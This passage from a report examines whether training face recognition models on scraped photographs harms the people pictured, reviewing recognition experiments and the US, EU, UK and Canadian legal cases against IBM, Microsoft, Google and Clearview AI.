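One possible harm is that a system recognises people more easily if it trained on their pictures. Dulhanty and Wong tested this on an ArcFace model that other researchers had trained on a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, with 5.2 million pictures of 93,431 people. They took test faces from VGGFace2 and compared names to find 5,902 people who were also in the training set and 3,229 who were not. From each group they picked 500 men and 500 women at random, with 50 pictures of each person.

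They then put one picture of a person among 1,027,058 MegaFace pictures of strangers and searched for it with another picture of the same person. They did this with each person's 50 pictures in turn, using the other 49 as queries, for a total of 2.45 million searches per group.

| Where the hidden picture ranked | People in the training set | People not in it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 79.71% | 75.73% |
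| In the top 10 | 90.82% | 86.58% |
| In the top 100 | 92.72% | 89.22% |

When searching among a million strangers, the model ranked the right picture first 75.73% of the time for people it had never trained on. The rate was about four percentage points higher for people in the training set, so staying out of it would have given people very little protection.

The gap was larger for women (80.93% against 74.17%) than for men (78.50% against 77.30%). This does not support the argument from bias, because it concerns the particular women in the training set and does not show that adding their pictures helps the system recognise other women.

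The experiment also does not prove that training caused the gap. People who appear on both lists of celebrities may be more famous and have clearer or more consistent pictures. Some may have been in the wrong group because the two datasets spelled their names differently. The hidden picture was also always among those searched, and the researchers set no threshold for a match. Police do set a threshold, and they search for people who may not be on the watchlist.

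Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, came closer to isolating the cause by training models with and without people who appeared in the test. They compared LFW with MS1MV2, another cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, and checked 24,000 pairs of similar pictures by hand. About 47% of the people in LFW's test were also in the training set, under 2,195 labels. They made one training set that dropped those labels and another that dropped 2,195 others instead, then trained models on each with six methods.

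At first, having the tested people in the training set brought no clear benefit. On the average of three LFW-based tests, four of the six methods did slightly worse with them. Some people's pictures were split across several labels (Arnold Schwarzenegger had at least three), and after the researchers merged these, all six methods did slightly better than without the tested people. Averaged over the six, the gain was zero on LFW itself, about 0.6 percentage points on faces with digitally added masks, and 1.0 point on pictures with noise designed to fool the software. (The paper gives a range of 0.04 to 1.01 points, but its row of averages appears to repeat the results of a single method.)

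Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) report a much larger figure in *Contamination at the Operating Point*. They trained a model on WebFace42M, a cleaned part of WebFace260M with about 2 million people, and tested it on pictures from the cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M that the model in Dulhanty and Wong's experiment was trained on. Using a separate model, they estimated that 88.6% of the people in the test were also in the training data. With the match threshold set to allow one false match per million comparisons of strangers, the model missed 1.38% of true matches. When they removed the overlapping people from the test, it missed 19.14%, nearly 14 times as many. Removing the same number of people at random made no such difference.

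The figure of 14 times exaggerates the difference for an individual. Dai and colleagues were studying how misleading published test scores can be, so they set a new, stricter threshold for the remaining people, whereas an operator would normally use one threshold for everyone. At the original threshold, the model missed 4.72% of true matches among people who were not in its training data, about 3.4 times the original rate, but still matched their pictures about 95% of the time. The difference of 3.3 percentage points is close to Dulhanty and Wong's 4, although the two tests measured different tasks.

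Dai and colleagues also found that the highest similarity scores between strangers were much lower when the strangers were in the training data. Only one pair in a million scored above 0.31, while the same fraction of pairs outside the training data scored above 0.53. Being in a training set may therefore make a person easier to find but less likely to be mistaken for someone else, which could help an innocent person walking past police cameras.

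Like Dulhanty and Wong, Dai and colleagues compared groups that may have differed in other ways. Öztürk and Marcel (2026), in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry*, avoided this problem by choosing at random which people to train on. They trained 180 models and measured how tightly each person's embeddings clustered. If training made no difference, a randomly chosen person from the training set would have a tighter cluster than a randomly chosen person outside it half the time. For models trained on 1,000 people, the best single measure ranked the trained person ahead almost every time. For models trained on 100,000, it did so only 64% to 73% of the time.

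Training therefore does affect the individual, but the effect shrinks as the training set grows. Tighter clusters do not necessarily mean more successful searches, and the randomised comparison stops at 100,000 people, far below the size of WebFace42M. Öztürk and Marcel also found that differences between photographs can matter as much as training. They estimate that, at 100,000 people, replacing frontal pictures with a mixture of frontal and profile views would change one of their measures by 0.26, compared with 0.21 for training. This is a good reason not to attribute all of the gap in the 2020 experiment to training.

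### Other harms and wrongs

A trained model can also leak information about the people in its training set. Someone with access to the model may be able to work out whether a particular person was included, or try to reconstruct a face. This risk is separate from being easier to recognise, because it requires an attack on the model and could affect someone whom no operator searches for.

Using a photograph without permission can be wrong even if it causes no measurable harm, just as a person who takes a neighbour's car for the night and returns it undamaged should still have asked. The argument for consent, if sound, would still hold if later experiments found that training had no effect on recognition. Developers who reply that the effect is only a few percentage points therefore do not address the lack of consent.

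The largest harm probably falls on people who were never in the training set. A feature extractor works on almost anyone, so everyone who dislikes being identifiable in public has some reason to object to it, though most of them have no photograph in the set to withdraw. Individual refusals to be included would hardly protect them. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the training set with merged labels had about 150,000 fewer pictures and two thousand fewer people than the original. The loss did not noticeably weaken the system, and five of the six methods did slightly better on average because the labels had been corrected.

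It makes sense to judge a collector of photographs by the effect of the whole collection, even if each person in it contributed almost nothing. Developers sometimes argue that using a photograph can hardly matter because one photograph makes almost no difference. But the collector is deciding whether to take millions of them, and together they do make a difference. The Oxford group's scraped dataset, for example, brought it almost level with Google.

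Consent is also limited here because people can give it only for themselves. Even if all 93,431 people in the cleaned Microsoft set had agreed to take part, the finished model would still have recognised strangers who had not. Someone who objects to being in Clearview's database has the same complaint whether the software was trained on scraped photographs or on photographs of paid volunteers.

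## United States law on training with faces

The United States has no general federal law on collecting face data, so most lawsuits over scraped faces rely on state law. The strongest state law is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008, which lets people sue a company without waiting for an official to act. It protects measurements of a face but not photographs, and it applies only to events in Illinois. Both limits have made it hard to use against companies that train models on scraped photographs.

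### What BIPA protects

BIPA's consent rule applies to "biometric identifiers", which include fingerprints, voiceprints and a "scan of hand or face geometry". The definition expressly excludes photographs. When two Illinois residents sued IBM over its Diversity in Faces dataset, IBM argued that this exclusion also covered anything computed from a photograph. Judge Kocoras (2020) rejected that argument in *Vance v. IBM*. He followed an earlier ruling against Google, which held that the identifier is the set of measurements, whether a company takes them in person or from a picture. IBM's reading would have excluded most face recognition from the law, because face recognition nearly always starts from a photograph.

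Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois listed the main duties in a March 2025 ruling in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*. A private company needs a person's written consent before it collects, buys or otherwise obtains their biometric data. It may not sell or profit from the data, and it may share the data only with consent or in a few other cases, such as under a warrant. Someone whose rights a company violates can claim either their actual losses or a fixed sum, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally.

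In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that each scan of the same person was a separate violation, which greatly increased these sums. A man who said that a railway company had made him scan his fingerprint about 1,500 times to enter its facilities could claim $7.5 million, according to Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*. In 2024 the Illinois legislature amended the law so that a company that repeatedly obtains the same identifier from the same person by the same method commits one violation, and the person can recover damages only once.

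In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, applied the amendment to cases already pending in 2024 (Inside Privacy, *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*). The judges were predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule (Hutchinson, *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*), so the state court could still disagree.

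The change matters for training because a dataset often has many pictures of each person, and a network processes each picture many times. A person with 50 pictures in a training set could have claimed at least $250,000 for reckless violations under the old rule, but can now claim no more than $5,000 unless their actual losses are higher. A dataset with 10,000 Illinois residents could still cost its maker between $10 million and $50 million.

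### Which step of training needs consent

Downloading photographs probably does not require consent under BIPA, because photographs are not biometric identifiers. Cropping them probably doesn't either. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois ruled in a lawsuit over the Photos app on Apple's devices, which detects faces, crops them and computes a "faceprint" for each to sort a user's album by person. *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judge rejected the claims about the crops but left for trial whether the faceprints are scans of face geometry and whether they can identify anyone.

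Training begins with the same steps, so computing an embedding is probably the first that requires consent, though this is disputed. An embedding distinguishes one face from another, which is what worried the Illinois legislature, but none of its numbers measures a particular feature. In June 2024 a federal judge dismissed a case against X, formerly Twitter, over a filter for pornographic images. Maatman, Donoho and Zmick, lawyers who advise companies, stress in *Illinois Federal Court Rejects Class Action* (2024) that the filter neither recognised faces nor recorded distinct measurements of them. A feature extractor is built for recognition, so the ruling is of only limited help to its developers.

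A decision four days later, *Zellmer v. Meta*, may help developers more. Lewis Brisbois' *2024 BIPA Developments* (2024) discusses the case, in which a man without a Facebook account complained that Facebook had computed a "face signature" from pictures of him that his friends uploaded. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, ruled for the company because the signature could not be used to identify him. A developer could argue the same about training, because the software typically uses each embedding to adjust the network and then discards it, and the label may be only a number. The argument is weaker for a dataset like MS-Celeb-1M, which came with names, and it fails for a reference database, where the operator keeps the embedding to identify someone.

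IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset was unusual because it included facial measurements as well as links to the pictures. The measurements fit the term "face geometry" better than an ordinary embedding does, so a company that downloaded the dataset could have obtained biometric identifiers without computing them itself.

### The Diversity in Faces lawsuits

Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, the two Illinois residents, had posted pictures of themselves on Flickr, and IBM's dataset included some of these pictures. In 2020 they sued IBM and, in separate cases, four companies that they said had obtained the set: Microsoft, Amazon, Google and FaceFirst, which sells face recognition. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* distinguishes these cases from earlier ones about a company's own users, because none of the companies had dealt with Vance or Janecyk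 directly.

The two men brought five claims against IBM under BIPA, including that it had collected, sold and disclosed their data without consent. They also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that IBM had unfairly kept a benefit gained at their expense. Judge Kocoras let most of the claims proceed in September 2020. He dismissed the claim that IBM had no public schedule for destroying the data, because that duty is owed to the public and its breach did not injure the two men personally. IBM also objected that BIPA does not apply outside Illinois. The test is whether the relevant events happened "primarily and substantially" in the state, and the judge wanted evidence of where IBM had scanned the faces.

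The judge never ruled on that evidence, because the two sides agreed to end the case. The two sides in the FaceFirst case did the same. IBM might well have won on this point, since one of its researchers stated in the Microsoft case that all the work was done in Yorktown Heights, New York, and that the servers were in Poughkeepsie.

*Vance v Microsoft* (2022), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, describes how Microsoft used its copies of the dataset. The dataset had at least 61 of Vance's photographs and 24 of Janecyk's, though the men appeared in only some of them. Two people working for Microsoft downloaded it in February 2019. A contractor in Washington State was designing a test for face recognition software that Microsoft was thinking of buying. He tried some of the pictures and found them too unlike passport photographs. An intern in New York needed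 several pictures of each person for a study of how people judge similar faces. She gave up on the dataset after about half an hour.

Judge James Robart ruled for Microsoft because neither of the people who obtained the dataset for the company had downloaded or examined it in Illinois. Vance and Janecyk had argued that they lived in Illinois and had taken the pictures, uploaded them and suffered the harm there. The judge found this insufficient, because other companies had collected the pictures and measured the faces. Facebook, by contrast, had scanned pictures that Illinois users uploaded to its own service. Microsoft might also have stored encrypted pieces of the dataset in Chicago, but that would not break the consent rule, which covers obtaining data and not storing it afterwards.

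Perkins Coie's *Amazon and Microsoft Win Summary Judgment in Illinois BIPA Lawsuits* reports that the same judge ruled for Amazon on the same day and for the same reasons, and that the Amazon staff involved were in Washington and Georgia. The judge also rejected the unjust enrichment claims, because there was no evidence that either company had benefited from the men's biometric data. The cases therefore leave open what would happen to a company that did train on such a set in Illinois.

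The Google case comes closer to that question. Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed it in March 2024 because the complaint did not describe anything Google had done in Illinois, according to Biometric Update's *Google's BIPA extraterritoriality dismissal provides key lessons*. Vance and Janecyk tried again, alleging that Google had about 1,200 employees in Chicago, had engineered its Pixel phone there and had wanted varied faces to improve the phone's face unlock, as MediaPost's *Google Must Face Privacy Suit* reports. In December 2024 the judge allowed the claims about consent and unjust enrichment but rejected the claim that Google had illegally profited from the data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flickr Users Advance Google Privacy Suit Over IBM Photo Database* (2024). Courthouse News quotes her warning that the case would be over if "nothing important with the dataset happened in Illinois".

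BIPA's limited geographic reach seriously weakens it as a limit on training, because a developer can download a dataset anywhere and the people pictured in it have no say in the location.

### The Clearview AI cases

Clearview AI has more obvious ties to Illinois. It argued that it had scraped the pictures and built its database in New York, but Judge Coleman declined to dismiss the case, citing allegations that the company had contracts with hundreds of public and private organisations in Illinois, according to Inside Privacy's *Court Rejects Dismissal of Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Against Clearview AI*. The lawsuits against Clearview are mainly about its reference database rather than any training on the same pictures.

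The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview in an Illinois state court in May 2020 and settled two years later. The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private companies access to its database unless it complies with BIPA, and requires it to let Illinois residents opt out. Clearview now sells only to government agencies and their contractors.

Other people had filed class actions, in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. A federal panel combined eleven of these cases before Judge Coleman. A nationwide class of everyone whose face was in the database claimed unjust enrichment and asked the court to declare Clearview's conduct unlawful. Illinois residents also had claims under BIPA. Californians, New Yorkers and Virginians had claims under laws that mostly concern the commercial use of someone's name or picture.

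Clearview could not pay a large sum, so the parties agreed that the class would receive the value of a 23% stake in the company, which was about $51.75 million in January 2024. The class would be paid if Clearview went public or was sold, or if a court-appointed official sold the class's rights to an investor. Until the end of September 2027, the official could instead demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval.

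Each Illinois claimant would get ten shares of the money, each claimant from the other three states five, and every other claimant one. If 100,000 people claimed from Illinois, 100,000 from the other three states together and 300,000 from the rest of the country, there would be 1.8 million shares. After the lawyers' 39.1%, about $31.5 million would remain, or $17.50 a share. An Illinois resident would receive $175, a Californian $87.50 and a Texan $17.50. The people with one share would make up 60% of the claimants and receive a sixth of the money.

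Judge Coleman approved the settlement in March 2025. The Seventh Circuit vacated her approval on 13 July 2026 in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, in an opinion by Judge Hamilton (2026). All the named plaintiffs who had agreed to the settlement came from the four favoured states, and no lawyer represented only the people with one share. The fund was fixed, so paying Illinois residents more left less for everyone else. Judge Hamilton thought that BIPA claims probably deserved more, and that equal shares would have been unfair to Illinois residents. But without separate representation for the others, the court could not tell whether ten to one was a fair ratio. He also noted as a possible warning sign that all eight original plaintiffs had refused the settlement and that the lead lawyers had replaced them.

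Two members of the nationwide class had appealed, and they also objected that the settlement did nothing to stop Clearview. The court rejected this objection. An injunction under BIPA could not have covered the whole country, and the ACLU had already won one that protected Illinois residents. The nationwide claim was speculative because Clearview had copied publicly visible pictures, and courts normally remedy unjust enrichment with money. Clearview was very unlikely to agree to give up its business, and a trial might have bankrupted it before it paid anyone.

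The objectors also disliked that the settlement would pay victims more as Clearview grew. Judge Hamilton called such criticisms thoughtful but found that their strength depended on privacy claims no court had tested. He left it to legislatures to decide whether the business should exist. That is reasonable for a judge reviewing a settlement, but the largest American case over scraped faces may therefore end without a ruling on whether the scraping was lawful. Public Citizen, whose lawyers represented the objectors, reports in *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation* that the case has gone back to the district court. The parties may negotiate a different settlement or return to litigation.

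### The free-speech defence

Clearview also argued that BIPA violated its First Amendment right to free speech. It said it was gathering public information, analysing it and publishing the results, much as a search engine does. The ACLU replied that taking a faceprint is an act rather than speech, like taking someone's fingerprints from a glass, and that Clearview could still look at the photographs and say what it liked about them.

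In August 2021 the state court refused to dismiss the ACLU's case, as Willkie's *BIPA claims based on photographs survives motion to dismiss* (2021) reports. The judge accepted that Clearview's work had some connection to speech. She applied intermediate scrutiny, which allows a law to restrict speech if it serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more than it needs to. She found that requiring consent for faceprints met that standard. Judge Coleman rejected the free-speech defence in the federal case the following year.

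Both decisions came early in the litigation, and the ACLU's settlement ended its case before a higher court could review the question. A university researcher who trains a model to publish findings might have a better free-speech argument than a company selling searches. But the state judge's reasoning was based on the act of taking a faceprint without consent, which the researcher also does.

### Orders to delete a model

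The original complaint in *Vance v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2020) asked the court to order IBM to delete the face data and retrieve it from everyone who had received it, which a payment alone would not achieve. The case settled without a ruling on that request.

In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, to delete any face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. The company also had to delete the photographs from closed accounts and the embeddings of users who had not expressly agreed to face recognition. Everalbum had combined faces from users' albums with public datasets to develop recognition software. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts, after promising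 to delete them.

A company that had to delete only the pictures could keep the model trained on them, and so keep most of what it gained by taking them. In 2023 the FTC also required Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them.

In a more recent case, the FTC accused the companies that supplied face images but not the one that trained models on them. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about 3 million user photographs to Clarifai, an AI company, which used them to train face recognition models. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* of 2026 resolved charges that OkCupid's owners had broken their promises to users. The order imposed no fine. According to the FTC, it forbids the owners to mislead people about their data in future. Although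 it was not accused of wrongdoing, Clarifai certified to the FTC in April 2026 that it had deleted the photographs and the models, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*.

Everalbum and OkCupid had made promises to their users, but someone who scrapes a public page has usually made none. The FTC would therefore have to show that the scraping was unfair, which is harder. An order against one company also does not apply to copies of a model that others have already downloaded.

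### What people outside Illinois can do

Someone whose face is in Clearview's database belongs to the nationwide class if they lived in the United States between July 2017 and June 2024 and did not opt out. They cannot collect anything now, but a new settlement could give them more than one share.

Some people can take the more immediate step of opting out of Clearview's search results. Opting out affects the reference database but does not undo any training. The company has extended its opt-out beyond Illinois to states where new laws required it, including California and Virginia. New York was not covered when Judge Hamilton wrote, although its state senate had passed a biometric privacy bill in June 2026. Texas also has a biometric law, but only its attorney general can enforce it. In 2024, Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion over Facebook's face recognition.

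People elsewhere can also sue under broader state laws on privacy or unfair business practices, though the Seventh Circuit called the California, New York and Virginia claims against Clearview "novel and untested". Virginia residents have brought similar claims against Google over faceprints from its Nest home cameras, according to Law360's *Google Faces Privacy Suit Over Nest Cam's Face Detection*. In a case about Ring doorbells, Amazon's lawyers argue that general laws cannot create biometric rights that legislators chose not to grant, according to Kimery's *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* (2026).

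Amazon's lawyers also say that the plaintiffs have not shown that Ring processed their own faces. It is even harder for people to prove that their faces were used to train a model. Vance and Janecyk could count their photographs in Diversity in Faces because IBM had shared the dataset with other researchers, but a company that trains on a private collection rarely lets outsiders look through it.

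## Law on scraped faces in Europe, Britain and Canada

The European Union, Britain and Canada have general privacy laws that cover almost any organisation handling information about people. These laws protect people without a special statute on face measurements like the one in Illinois, and regulators can issue orders and fines without waiting for anyone to sue. In principle, this is much stronger protection against scraping than most Americans have. Clearview AI has faced rulings in all three places and lost most of them, but it is not known to have paid any of the fines.

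### How the GDPR classifies a photograph

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. A photograph of a recognisable face is personal data even without a name. Organisations may not process "special categories" of personal data unless one of ten exceptions applies. These categories include data about health and religion, and biometric data used "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone.

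A photograph does not belong to a special category of personal data just because it shows a face. The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data resulting from "specific technical processing" that allows or confirms a person's unique identification. Alice's holiday picture is therefore ordinary personal data, both on her page and on the scraper's disk. If Clearview computes an embedding from the picture and stores it for searches, the embedding is biometric data whose purpose is to identify her.

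Training is harder to classify. The trainer also computes embeddings that can tell Alice apart from other people, and these arguably meet the definition of biometric data. But the stricter rules also depend on purpose, and the trainer wants a network that will identify people other than Alice. In its guidelines on video cameras, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's national regulators agree common positions, treats purpose as a separate condition. If so, training on a set like MegaFace, which has group numbers but no names, could fall under the ordinary rules.

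The counter-argument is that training means sorting pictures by identity, and that a number that picks out one person's pictures from 672,057 groups identifies that person well enough. Neither reading is obviously wrong. A similar distinction between measuring a face and identifying someone helped Facebook in the American case *Zellmer*.

### Which legal ground a scraper could claim

Even ordinary personal data may be used only on one of six legal grounds. Consent is one, but scrapers have not asked for it. Four others (a contract, a legal duty, saving a life and a public task) rarely fit a company that copies strangers' pictures. The sixth is "legitimate interests", and a scraper who relies on it has to pass three tests:

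1. The interest must be lawful. The EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that a purely commercial interest can qualify.
2. The processing must be necessary, so a developer who could have paid volunteers has some explaining to do.
3. The interests of the people in the pictures must not outweigh the developer's. Their reasonable expectations count here, and children's interests count especially.

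The French regulator, CNIL, decided that Clearview failed the third test because people who post a picture do not expect it to end up in a search tool for police. A trainer who keeps no searchable database has a better case. In the experiments on MS-Celeb-1M and WebFace42M, being in the training set made people only a few percentage points easier to recognise. But the trainer still collects pictures of a great many people, and MegaFace's included children.

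In an opinion of December 2024, the EDPB accepted that legitimate interests could sometimes justify training an AI model on scraped data. It also concluded that if a developer had no valid legal ground, a regulator could order it to delete the dataset or even the model. The FTC used a similar remedy against Everalbum.

If training embeddings are special category data, the trainer needs one of the ten exceptions as well as a legitimate interest. A university could try to use the exception for scientific research, which requires a basis in EU or national law and safeguards for the people concerned. Privately funded work can also count as scientific research under the GDPR, but selling the finished software does not.

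In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, suggested a further exception for special-category data that ends up in AI training sets. Developers would have to try to keep such data out and remove any they found. The exception could help a company whose text collection happens to mention people's illnesses, but it would be of little use to someone who collects faces on purpose.

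### Pictures a person has "manifestly made public"

The most attractive exception for a scraper covers data that the person concerned has "manifestly made public". Suppose Alice posts a portrait under her own name on a page that anyone can open. She surely wants people to see her face and connect it with her name, and Clearview's software makes roughly that connection.

The exception applies only if the person in the picture published the data themselves, which rules out many scraped pictures, such as a friend's upload, a newspaper photograph or a parent's album. The person must also have deliberately made the data public. In 2023 the Court of Justice required a clear choice to make it accessible to the general public, and someone who never looked at a site's default settings may not have made that choice.

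Alice's portrait passes both tests, so the dispute is over what she published. The EDPB takes the position, in its guidelines on police use of face recognition, that publishing a photograph does not make public the biometric data that software can extract from it. The law's definition of biometric data refers to data that *result from* technical processing, so there is none for Alice to publish until someone runs the extractor. A scraper could object that the embedding contains nothing that was not already in the picture, which is mathematically true but does not change the legal definition.

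The Court of Justice read the exception similarly narrowly in a 2024 case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems. He had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event, and the court held that this did not entitle Meta to process other data about his orientation that it had gathered elsewhere. The regulators' reading of the exception seems better, though the court has not yet applied it to an embedding. The exception also lifts only the special-category ban, so a scraper who successfully relied on it for Alice's portrait would still have to pass the three tests for legitimate interests.

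### The AI Act's ban on untargeted scraping

The EU's AI Act also directly bans Clearview's method. Article 5(1)(e) prohibits selling, putting into service or using AI systems that "create or expand facial recognition databases through the untargeted scraping of facial images" from the internet or security cameras. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and the rules on fines on 2 August 2025.

The maximum fine under the AI Act is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies and start-ups, it is the lower of the two. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million therefore risks at most €700,000, while the GDPR allows a fine of up to €20 million for a company of any size. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act that mainly postponed the duties for high-risk systems and left this ban unchanged.

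The Act does not define a "facial recognition database", so it is unclear whether the term covers a set used only for training. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 support both readings. They describe a database as any collection organised for rapid search by a computer, and they require only that it can be used for face recognition, even if it also has other purposes. Almost any organised training set would meet this test. Dulhanty and Wong, for instance, ran searches through a million MegaFace pictures.

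But the guidelines exclude collections that nobody uses to recognise people, such as AI training or testing sets that do not identify the people in them. MegaFace, with its numbered groups, probably fits this exclusion. MS-Celeb-1M is a worse fit because its pictures came with names. The exclusion plainly does not cover Clearview's collection.

The exclusion is defensible. The Act's preamble justifies the ban by the feeling of mass surveillance that such databases create, and a set that nobody searches contributes to that feeling only indirectly. But every searchable database needs an extractor, and the exclusion lets developers keep scraping faces to build one. The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, which could read the ban more widely.

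Two other details of the ban favour trainers. It covers only "untargeted" scraping, which collects whatever faces it comes across, whereas VGG Face and MS-Celeb-1M were built by searching for particular names. A developer might call a search for 100,000 listed celebrities targeted, though the guidelines address the trick of building a general database one person at a time. The ban also covers only creating or expanding a database, so training on a set scraped before February 2025, as many researchers still do, seems to fall outside it. The GDPR therefore remains the more important law for most training.

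### European fines on Clearview AI

European regulators imposed all of their fines on Clearview under the GDPR, before the AI Act's ban took effect. When a company has an office in the EU, one national regulator normally takes the lead. Clearview has no EU office, so each country had to bring its own case.

| Regulator | Decision | Fine | Order | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete data on people in Italy | No known payment |
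| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete data on people in Greece | No known payment |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete within two months | No proof of compliance, so a further €5.2 million in 2023 |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | End the violations or pay up to €5.1 million more | Clearview called the decision unenforceable |

These fines total €95.7 million, including the French penalty for ignoring the first order. The Austrian regulator also found in 2023 that Clearview had broken the law, but imposed no fine.

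Matthias Marx, a Hamburg resident, complained that Clearview held pictures of him. In January 2021 the city's regulator ordered the company to delete the mathematical profile of his face, but not the photographs. As long as Clearview kept the photographs, it could compute a new profile from them.

In *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces"), an article for the Czech site Lupa.cz, Vlačihová describes the Clearview case as a test of Europe's means of enforcing the GDPR that is going badly so far.

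### The British case

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU. In May 2022 its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice over its scraping of UK residents' pictures. Unlike the fines in the table, this one led to a long court battle, which has been entirely about whether British law applies to Clearview.

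Clearview initially won its appeal in October 2023 at the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the regulator. 5 Essex Chambers' *A clearer view of material scope* (2025) reports that the tribunal accepted that the service could affect people in Britain even though no British customer used it. But the tribunal decided that Clearview's work for its clients, which were foreign police and security agencies, fell outside the law's subject matter, so the ICO had no power to impose the fine.

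The ICO appealed, and in October 2025 three judges overturned that decision. According to the official summary of the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the case raised two main questions.

The first issue was whether the law covers a company with no base in Britain. It does if the company's processing is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people there. Clearview's software gathers and indexes pictures without anyone watching a particular person, but the judges held that monitoring can be automated. Collecting, sorting and storing data automatically can be enough if someone, possibly another organisation, may later use it to profile people. The judges also held that a company is covered if its processing relates to monitoring by its clients. When a client runs a search, the pages it links to may well show where the person has been and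 with whom.

The second question was whether having foreign police clients exempted Clearview from the GDPR. The GDPR does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, and Clearview argued that regulating its service would interfere with the work of foreign states. The Upper Tribunal read the exclusion as covering only activities over which EU member states have kept control, so a private company does not qualify by selling to a foreign government.

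The ruling is less useful against a foreign developer who uses British faces only for training. The law requires the company's processing to be connected with monitoring the behaviour of the same people whose data it processes. A developer in California might train on Alice's picture and keep no searchable record of her. Its customers may then monitor many people, but her picture will not help them find her in particular. The developer could plausibly argue that neither the British nor the European GDPR applies.

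The Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal in December 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), and the Court of Appeal listed the case for 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three grounds of appeal as the campaign group Privacy International, which supports the regulator, described them to the court:

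1. Does Clearview itself monitor people's behaviour? If so, it loses the whole appeal.
2. If not, is its processing related to monitoring by its clients?
3. If it is, does the law exempt that processing because the clients are foreign states?

Clearview therefore has to win on the first ground and at least one of the others. The company denies that its technology monitors behaviour and argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

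No judgment had been reported by early December 2026. The courts have dealt only with jurisdiction in the more than four years since the ICO imposed the fine. If Clearview loses, the case returns to the First-tier Tribunal, which will consider whether the company broke the law and deserved the fine.

### "Publicly available" photographs in Canada

Canadian courts have got further. Canada's private-sector privacy laws generally require consent, with an exception for "publicly available" information. In February 2021 the federal privacy commissioner and those of Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec published a joint report on Clearview, which had sold its service to the national police. The commissioners concluded that the exception did not cover Clearview's scraping, according to the Canadian law firm BLG (2026). They recommended that the company stop serving Canadian clients, stop collecting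 Canadians' faces and delete those it had. Clearview refused, and the three provincial commissioners then ordered it to comply.

In British Columbia and Alberta, "publicly available" has a narrower meaning in law than in everyday English. The legal definition lists sources that include books, magazines and newspapers, and the commissioners did not think it covered social media. Torys' *BC court requires Clearview AI's facial recognition software to comply* (2025) reports that Clearview relied on the exception for publicly available information to cover the "facial vectors", or embeddings, that it derived from the photographs. Clearview also argued that a reasonable person would consider its purpose appropriate.

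British Columbia's Court of Appeal rejected Clearview's case in February 2026, holding that the commissioner had reasonably found the information not to be "publicly available", according to Torkin Manes' *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*. The judges decided only whether the commissioner's finding was reasonable, not whether it was correct. Clearview applied in April for permission to appeal, and the application was still pending in June, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026).

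Clearview lost its case in Alberta in May 2025, although the Court of King's Bench, the province's main trial court, accepted its argument that parts of the privacy law infringed freedom of expression, as WeirFoulds' *Breaking boundaries* reports. The law's exception to the consent requirement was so narrow that the judge was concerned the law would also catch ordinary search engines, which have to copy web pages to index them. He widened the exception to cover material that people had intentionally made public on the internet. But the law also requires companies to have a reasonable purpose, whether or not they need consent, and the judge agreed with the privacy commissioner that Clearview had none.

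Alberta's Court of Appeal upheld the commissioner's findings against Clearview AI on 4 December 2026, including the lack of a reasonable purpose (Mach, 2026, *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law*). Earlier that year, the Court of Quebec confirmed that Quebec's privacy law also applied to the company. Mach adds that a photographer is trying to bring a class action in Quebec, claiming that Clearview infringed Canadians' copyright by copying their pictures.

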